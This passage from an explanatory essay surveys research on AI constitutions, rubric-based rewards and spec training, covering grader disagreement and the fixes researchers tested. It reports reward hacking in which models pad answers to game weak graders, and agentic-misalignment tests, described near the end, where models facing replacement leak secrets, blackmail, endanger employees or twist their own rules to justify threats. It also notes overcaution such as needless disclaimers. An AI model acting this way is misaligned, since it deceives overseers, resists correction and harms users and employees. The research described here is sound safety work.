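| Two different models agree on which answer a principle favors | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Two coin flips would match 50% of the time, so 73% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Refinement increased agreement between the language model and the majority vote, but it barely increased agreement between different models on what a principle means.

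Part of that disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model. When the same model applied the same original principles twice, it chose the same answer 80.5% of the time. Its choices therefore differed in about 20% of cases, compared with about 28% between different models. Differences in how the models interpret the principles account for perhaps 8 of those 28 points, and the rest would occur even if a developer never changed models.

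Different lists of principles can also explain the same choices equally well. On one dataset, two models produced lists that each matched people's choices about 66% of the time. One list favored answers that show understanding of the user's concern, while the other favored practical advice about cash flow. A list that predicts people's choices may therefore have little to do with their reasons.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should test a constitution together with the grader that applies it. A good score with one grader is weak evidence that the same principles will work well with another.

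### Human labelers disagree too

People also interpret instructions differently, so these results don't by themselves favor human labels. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda at Cisco had three people and three language models apply the same detailed definitions of harmful intent to 392 conversations.

| Category | Cases that split the people | Cases that split the models |
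|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The models were far more consistent on nonviolent crime, a broad category that includes copyright infringement and drug manufacturing. On harassment, the difference was only about two conversations. When most people and most models reached opposite verdicts, the people had often put the conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it was also a nonviolent crime.

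Buyl and colleagues also found inconsistency in human labels. When all the applicable principles favored the same answer, annotators had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. But these annotators had not worked from the 21 principles, and some of the apparent mistakes may be GPT-4o's.

Consistency is also less valuable if the models are consistently wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently.

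### Adding rulings and rewriting principles

The definitions in the Cisco study are long, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, including rulings on cases such as criticism of a public figure's work. Berlin and Swanda run several models on real conversations and look for where they disagree. A model then traces each disagreement to an unclear passage in the definition and drafts a change, which a person accepts or rejects. The person no longer labels every conversation but must keep deciding what the category should include.

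On one measure, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the full document reduced disagreement between two models from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. Part of this drop may have occurred because the document defines harassment more narrowly. It excludes fiction with no real target and hostility toward the AI, which leaves fewer conversations to disagree about.

Models also disagree about how to apply longer documents. In 93% of the cases where the smallest OpenAI model in the study disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller model had flagged too much, often because it reacted to harmful words and ignored the exceptions. The strongest models still disagreed in 191 cases. In most of the cases that the researchers checked, the models cited different passages of the same document. Adding rulings had settled many cases but created conflicts between rulings.

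Telling the grader how to interpret the principles takes less work. He et al. wrote 12 instructions based on methods that judges use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal text or following the law's purpose. For the five principles that had caused the most disagreement among their models, giving every model the same instruction usually reduced the disagreement. Many of the instructions helped with some principles, but only a few helped with others, so a developer would have to test each principle separately.

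They also had a language model rewrite principles to make them less ambiguous. To measure ambiguity, they had one model judge each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction, and calculated the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of the 12 readings that gave verdict $y$. $D$ is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if they split evenly. For the requirement to "minimize overall threats to humanity", $D$ averaged 0.413, equivalent to one differing reading in every conversation. After a rewrite to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033, equivalent to one differing reading in about every twelfth conversation.

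The gain can come from changing what the principle requires. One original principle required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, and its replacement only forbids them to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version but arguably fails the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. The new version would also allow a neutral description of torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes did not think the meaning had shifted substantially, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the author wanted. All 12 readings came from one model, so the low scores don't show that different models would agree.

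### Learning from decided cases

Courts also rely on precedents, past decisions that guide later ones. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried this on three Reddit communities' decisions about whether to remove comments and two demographic groups' ratings of how toxic posts are. For each new case, software retrieves similar past cases. A person or a language model picks those close enough to count as precedents, and the verdicts in those precedents determine the new one.

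In four of the five groups, applying precedents matched the group's own verdicts significantly better than using written guidelines did. Accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points higher when people applied the precedents and 21 to 33 points higher when language models did. These gains depended on making the precedents binding, since no group improved significantly when people reviewed the precedents and then gave their own verdict.

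Someone first has to decide the past cases, and each decision is an instance label, so the method saves less labor than a principle was supposed to. Retrieving more past cases usually raised accuracy, but it gives the person more to read for each new case.

Precedents also need interpretation. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that several rules can fit the same past decisions, and judges then choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. He still sees a role for cases alongside principles, because applying a rule to varied situations makes its meaning more specific. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a collection of decided cases to accompany an AI constitution. People could then challenge a verdict by arguing that the precedent was wrong or that the new case is different. The paper also raises the question of who should write this case law, because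 its writers will decide much of what the constitution means in practice.

### Recording reasons and asking the public

A choice between two answers doesn't show why someone made it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both chatbot answers politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed a little snarky in asking the user to rephrase the message in English. Someone who saw only the choice could easily guess that the annotator wanted more detail.

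Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such written reasons into principles, and added others from a survey about how AI should behave. People strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone. The first constitution put more emphasis on ethics and safety, but models trained on the two had similar benchmark scores. The comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the survey. Collecting reasons also takes more work than collecting choices alone.

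In its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked the public directly for principles. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. He et al. point out that one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers filtered out many contradictions, but some remained.

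Voting may also favor vague principles. He and colleagues note that ambiguous wording in legislation helps people reach agreement because each side can support the meaning it prefers. The public may therefore agree most easily on the principles that give a grader the least guidance.

### Opinions that change with the wording

People may endorse a clear principle without having a settled opinion about it. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions on subjects they have never thought about. In a 1964 study of political opinions, many people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated. Wording also affects people's choices, such as when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Someone who supports "protecting users from harm" might therefore oppose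 "restricting what users can read", even if a grader would apply both in much the same way.

People can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. To one person a helpful answer is informative, to another it is emotionally supportive, and to a third it contains practical steps. Asking each of them again won't reveal the difference, because each may answer consistently.

Instance labels have similar problems. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, but the average rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, which is harder to explain by chance.

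They acknowledge, however, that comparing two actual answers can be easier than stating an abstract preference. Before adopting a principle, a developer could wait a few weeks and ask its supporters about a reworded version, and also have them judge some answers that the principle would decide between. If the supporters reject the answers it favors, their support for the principle is a poor guide to what they want from the chatbot.

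## Training a model against an imperfect rubric

When people judge the answers a principle favors, they test the principle only on answers that already exist. When a developer uses the principle as a reward, the model writes new answers, and training makes the kinds that score highly more common. Boundary errors therefore do more harm in a reward than in training labels.

### How training finds a grader's mistakes

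Suppose the support team's grader wrongly approves a certain kind of reply, which makes up 1% of the chatbot's replies. If the team trains a classifier on the grader's verdicts, about 1% of the labels will be wrong for this reason, however long training lasts. If the team instead uses the verdicts as a reward to train the chatbot, these replies can become more common. If each round of training doubled their odds, they would make up 91% of replies after ten rounds.

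In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often 16, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 15 answers get the same reward and a 16th gets slightly more because of a grader's mistake, the 16th has an advantage of 3.9 and the others have −0.26. Even a tiny mistake has this effect, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels out its size.

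### Turning a rubric into a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt usually has its own rubric, but one rubric still covers many answers because the model answers each prompt many times. If the model writes 16 answers per prompt on each of five passes through the data, the grader applies each rubric to 80 answers.

The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

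$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric can also list faults, which earn their weight when the answer avoids them.

The table uses a made-up rubric to score two answers to "My baby has a fever," a prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
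|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months with a fever needs medical care right away | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends frequent feeding | 2 | No | Yes |
| Warns against aspirin | 2 | No | Yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **9/15 = 0.60** | **10/15 = 0.67** |

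The padded answer leaves out the most important advice but still scores higher, because the three easy criteria it meets are together worth more points than the one it misses.

### The case for rubrics

Supporters argue that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to subjects without an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, then trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For comparison, they trained another copy on overall scores from 1 to 10 that the same grader gave without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on multiple-choice science questions.

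In a smaller experiment, rubrics written by models worked about as well as those written by physicians, with HealthBench scores of 35.9% and 34.8%, though the models had reference answers to work from. Plain overall scores led to a result of 23.9%. Adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised that by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12.

In the best method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, rather than using the weighted sum. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of that gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. The multiple-choice results are less open to this objection.

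*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with reward models trained on preferences. For each of 130,000 instructions, a language model looked at answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. On InFoBench, which tests how well a model follows detailed instructions, the starting model scored 78.1. Training with checklists raised this to 84.1, and training with two leading reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered it to 76.1. Only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks, though one of the reward models did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

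Rubrics can also reduce the need for instance labels. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) had a model list the errors in incorrect solutions to technical problems. The grader then accepted a new solution only if it contained none of the listed errors. Training with this reward raised accuracy by up to 45% over training with a general model judge. It came close to training with an answer key while using as few as a fifth of the correct answers. Developers can also combine a rubric with an answer key when one is available. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which the combination worked better than either alone.

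### A weak grader and a strong one

The checklist researchers saw an early sign of reward hacking when some models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the problem systematically in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their team overlaps with Gunjal and colleagues, so some of the criticism comes from people who had promoted the method.

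Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference and was not used in training. On answers the model gave before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with it on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

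Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

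The weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, which suggests that the model was learning to trigger the grader's mistakes. The high starting figures don't prove this, because random grading errors also produce new credits. The share could also rise simply because the model runs out of real improvements.

HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. With the weak grader, the medical model improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed near that score. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again rose by about 25 points.

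A better grader therefore helps, as it did with OpenAI's rule-based rewards, but even the strong grader gave credit for many criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 such mistakes into three kinds. The examples here illustrate them with the fever rubric.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The answer mentions babies under three months but doesn't say they need care right away |
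| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer says to watch the baby closely, and the grader credits it with listing warning signs |
| Checking the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer says to be careful with medicines, and the grader credits it with warning against aspirin |

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. This suggests that a stronger grader reduces these errors without removing their causes. However, a language model sorted the mistakes into types, so its biases may account for some of the similarity.

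Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper way to decide when to stop. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's score could not be used this way because it was still rising near the end of training.

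### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without it.

The panel agreed that the trained model satisfied the rubric better, but still found its answers worse overall. The rubric did not adequately cover the faults that made those answers worse. If the training grader had simply misapplied the rubric, the panel would have applied it more accurately and would not have agreed that the trained model satisfied it better.

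The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

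The main limitation of this result is that the judges were models. In a separate test on single criteria, the panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human raters typically agree with one another, but the researchers didn't compare its overall preferences with those of experts. When working without the rubric, the judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may have contributed to their preference for the original model.

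Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who were not shown the rubrics compared an untrained model with one trained on rubrics. Both usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers. On science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons it decided, and the other in 1%. A firmer verdict would require physicians and scientists to read the answers.

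### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the main problem is the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision, rather than incomplete rubrics. Training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts raised its rubric score, based on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness score, based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care.

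The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference.

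The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. It loses all of the group's credit if it violates the group's failure clause, such as one against delaying urgent care.

Suppose the fever rubric puts the medical-care and warning-sign criteria in one group, the three home-care criteria in another, and tone in a third. The short answer still scores 9/15, or 0.60, but the padded answer now scores 7/15, or 0.47. Under the weighted sum, listing the warning signs always adds 0.20 to the reward. With grouping, it adds 0.53 if the answer also gives the advice about medical care, and nothing otherwise. If the model gives that advice in one answer out of ten, listing the warning signs adds about 0.05 on average.

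| Training | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how a developer combines criteria matters. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. Missing criteria could explain part of the two-thirds that remained after grouping, and ProRubric's failure clauses also add penalties that the original rubrics lacked. The loss could therefore come from both how the criteria were combined and which criteria were missing.

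ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material can earn credit in another group of criteria. Putting every criterion into a single group would close this loophole, but with that setup, all the answers within about two-thirds of the answer groups got the same reward. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

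The damage also depends on the task. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. Searching less for high-scoring answers may also help. When the researchers trained the model to imitate prepared answers from all four areas, each chosen from six by rubric score, its appropriateness in medicine rose to 66.3. The comparison isn't clean, because the model had not written those answers itself. The same kind of training also lowered a larger model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 12 points.

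### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the rubric as it is but ignores a random selection of criteria, typically 30% to 50%, at each training step. It uses the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the scores stay comparable. With 50% dropout, an answer that beats the others on only one criterion loses its lead about half the time, while an answer that is better on ten criteria loses its whole lead only about once in 1,000 steps. In theory, this makes a trick that satisfies a single criterion less rewarding than a broad improvement.

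The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as a stronger judge. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Using 50% dropout raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. At 60% dropout, the medical score was 27.7%, slightly lower than without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what matters.

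Dropout mainly slows the decline. The best medical score at any point in training was almost the same with and without it, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout there. The evidence is thin because nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers repeated one setting, medical training of a 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

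Random dropout is also less effective when a rubric states the same requirement twice. Dropout at 50% removes both copies only about 25% of the time, and any remaining copy still rewards the behavior. Copied labeling functions cause a similar problem for a label model. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

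### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this with several language models. In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An attacking model writes a bad answer that passes, such as one that names Paris but places it in Asia. If the grader gives this answer full marks and another model confirms that the mistake is serious, a third model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

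The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, those from the best earlier method 74.0%, and RubricArmor's 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing concrete bad answers. A model, like a person who writes rules, seems to find gaps more easily by looking at actual cases.

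The better rubrics also led to better training. The researchers trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics. The researchers describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The system depends on a model to confirm each fault, so it will miss any fault that model doesn't recognize.

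### Reward models trained on instance labels

Models also exploit reward models learned from instance labels. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. The model in training learned to exploit this and kept apologizing until training collapsed. The support team's reward for the word "sorry" would have a similar effect, but in the paper's case nobody had written a rule rewarding apologies.

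Yang and colleagues compare their results with those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose 2023 study of learned reward models also found that true quality rose, peaked and then fell as training continued to optimize the reward. Developers call this over-optimization. *PIRA* (2025) lists common remedies, such as combining several reward models or limiting how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in a test with rubrics, such a limit preserved appropriateness only when it was strict enough to stop most of the learning.

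These studies don't establish whether rubrics or learned reward models fail sooner, because none trains against both for the same length of time and tracks the decline. The checklist study comes closest, and checklists did better than reward models on most of its benchmarks. But its models learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, which left little room for them to find exploits.

A faulty rubric is easier to repair than a faulty reward model. To stop models from writing overviews, the checklist researchers added one criterion to every checklist: the answer must address the request directly. Repairing a reward model usually means collecting new labels and retraining it. Either way, someone has to notice the fault first, and reading individual answers is a good way to do so. The rubric score rose during the training that produced a 10,000-character reply to "My baby has a fever", but a parent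 who read that reply would probably have marked it down.

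## Whether explaining a rule makes it generalize better

The rubrics behind the 10,000-character reply about a baby's fever listed what an answer should contain, but not why a parent would need it. A nurse who knows that the parent has to decide quickly would open with advice on whether to see a doctor and leave out most of the rest. A model might use a reason in the same way. If so, explaining a rule would help the model generalize, that is, behave as the rule's author would want in situations that training did not include.

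### Anthropic's preference for judgment

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave in *Claude's Constitution*. They expect good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules to generalize better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints". They generally prefer to cultivate judgment because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, though they grant that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around.

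Askell and colleagues give the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." The rule is too broad, since someone who misses a friend who has moved away probably doesn't need a therapist. The researchers also worry that a model trained to follow the rule even when it does the person no good might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. It could then act that way in unrelated conversations, for example by adding needless disclaimers to a simple answer about taxes. The "refund" rule, by contrast, mislabels only messages that contain that word.

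The constitution also contains some absolute rules, called hard constraints. They include a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026) and a requirement not to "kill or disempower" humanity (Semafor, *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'*, 2026). Askell and colleagues think firm rules make the most sense where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. They try to explain these rules too, but Claude isn't supposed to use the explanation to make exceptions, even if someone convinces it that ethics requires one. Schauer would call this rule-based decision-making, while Anthropic wants Claude to make particularistic decisions nearly everywhere else.

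### OpenAI's preference for explicit rules

OpenAI relies more on written rules. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the root-level rules, which are mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Context can override guidelines, the lowest level, so the model may swear when a user asks for a realistic pirate. Many instructions set defaults for ordinary questions, such as how much explanation to include with code. A model could in theory derive some of these from broader principles, but OpenAI considers that impractical during a conversation and less predictable for users.

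OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives further arguments for specific rules. A model has only the current conversation to work from, and that rarely includes the user's full circumstances. A specific rule can settle many judgment calls in advance, so similar requests get similar answers. Greater intelligence helps where there is a right answer, as in math, but it doesn't determine which tradeoffs between values to make. And if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, because that would be left to the model.

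One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under OpenAI's spec, the model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. A model that reasons from a general principle about avoiding harm could easily ask for that justification.

Some explicit rules become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI's spec advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations. Newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for teenage users in December 2025 and, in August 2026, removed outdated guidance for models older than its reasoning models.

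The two companies' approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. Anthropic keeps some absolute rules. OpenAI gives reasons and examples for many of its own, wants models to follow their spirit as well as their letter, and accepts that explicit rules won't cover everything that matters. Anthropic's main argument is a prediction about how models generalize, which experiments can test. OpenAI's rests largely on predictability and public debate, which would still matter if explaining rules made them generalize better.

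### Two values from the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows program, tested that prediction in May in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They start from the premise that examples of good behavior leave the reason for it open. A chatbot might prefer cream cheese to Brie because cream cheese is more affordable or more American, or only as a matter of taste.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic documents (written by a language model) about the first spec, and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. This step is called midtraining because it comes between a model's initial training on general text and the fine-tuning that teaches it how to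 behave. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The two copies learned different values from those conversations. The copy with the affordability documents chose cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, which the cheese conversations never covered. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents seem to have changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations. The models could have absorbed each value from the documents alone, which discuss it at length, but copies trained without the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

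### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment gives reasons for a model to accept being replaced. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means when a model can't be sure of its facts. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models were midtrained on documents about this spec, then trained on conversations that followed it. Each conversation had a single exchange and no email tools, so the tests were very different from the training.

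For comparison, Li and colleagues used the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. In this stage, a model answers requests with the spec in its prompt and writes out how the spec applies. The developer then removes the spec from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the spec without seeing it. The full method continues with reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues did not use.

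| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Deliberative alignment produced 40 of the 47 points of improvement on Qwen3 but only 20 of the 63 on Qwen2.5, so the documents mattered much more for the older model. Qwen3's developer had already trained it to reason before answering, which may be why examples of reasoning helped it more.

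Midtraining also reduced how many conversations the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

A 40-fold saving would let 2,000 conversations replace 80,000, but this figure doesn't count the documents. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The total amount of training text would then hardly change.

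On Qwen3, the advantage also disappeared when training included enough conversations with written reasoning. Harmful actions fell almost to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer detect a difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out. This part of the study used only one training run per setting.

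The order of training may matter too. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter worried that a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see and merely play along. A member of the research team replied that the misalignment tests had used models already trained as assistants, to see whether the method would work on finished products. In the cheese experiment, the models were trained on the documents before they learned to act as assistants, so the commenter's concern applies more to the misalignment tests.

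### Reasons or more rules

To compare the two companies' approaches more directly, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one expanded each rule into many subrules. The last two were equally long, and all three led to the same amount of training text.

Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and found what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. A model might read a rule about protecting the company as permission to threaten the executive who plans to replace it.

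| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The best evidence that reasons help comes from a comparison that kept the core rules and the amount of training the same. The result fits Fuller's view that people need to know a rule's purpose to know what it covers. For example, the wording of a rule about protecting the company might allow a threat, which a reason such as keeping people safe from the agent would rule out.

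The result does not show that Anthropic's document is better than OpenAI's. Subrules also helped, as OpenAI's position would predict, and the spec with only five rules poorly represents a long document with examples and explanations. Both companies also combine reasons with detailed guidance, which none of the three specs does. The clear advantage of giving reasons was in how the models argued, and it was only two percentage points on Qwen3.

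### Good behavior with and without its reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effort at Anthropic, also from May. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The team first generated scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training the model on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only to 15%.

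The team then generated answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant had behaved well in the earlier transcripts too, but with the instruction it more often discussed its ethical reasons. In one transcript, it points out that changing performance data would amount to falsifying records. Training on answers generated with the best instruction reduced misbehavior to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Expanding the training set to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

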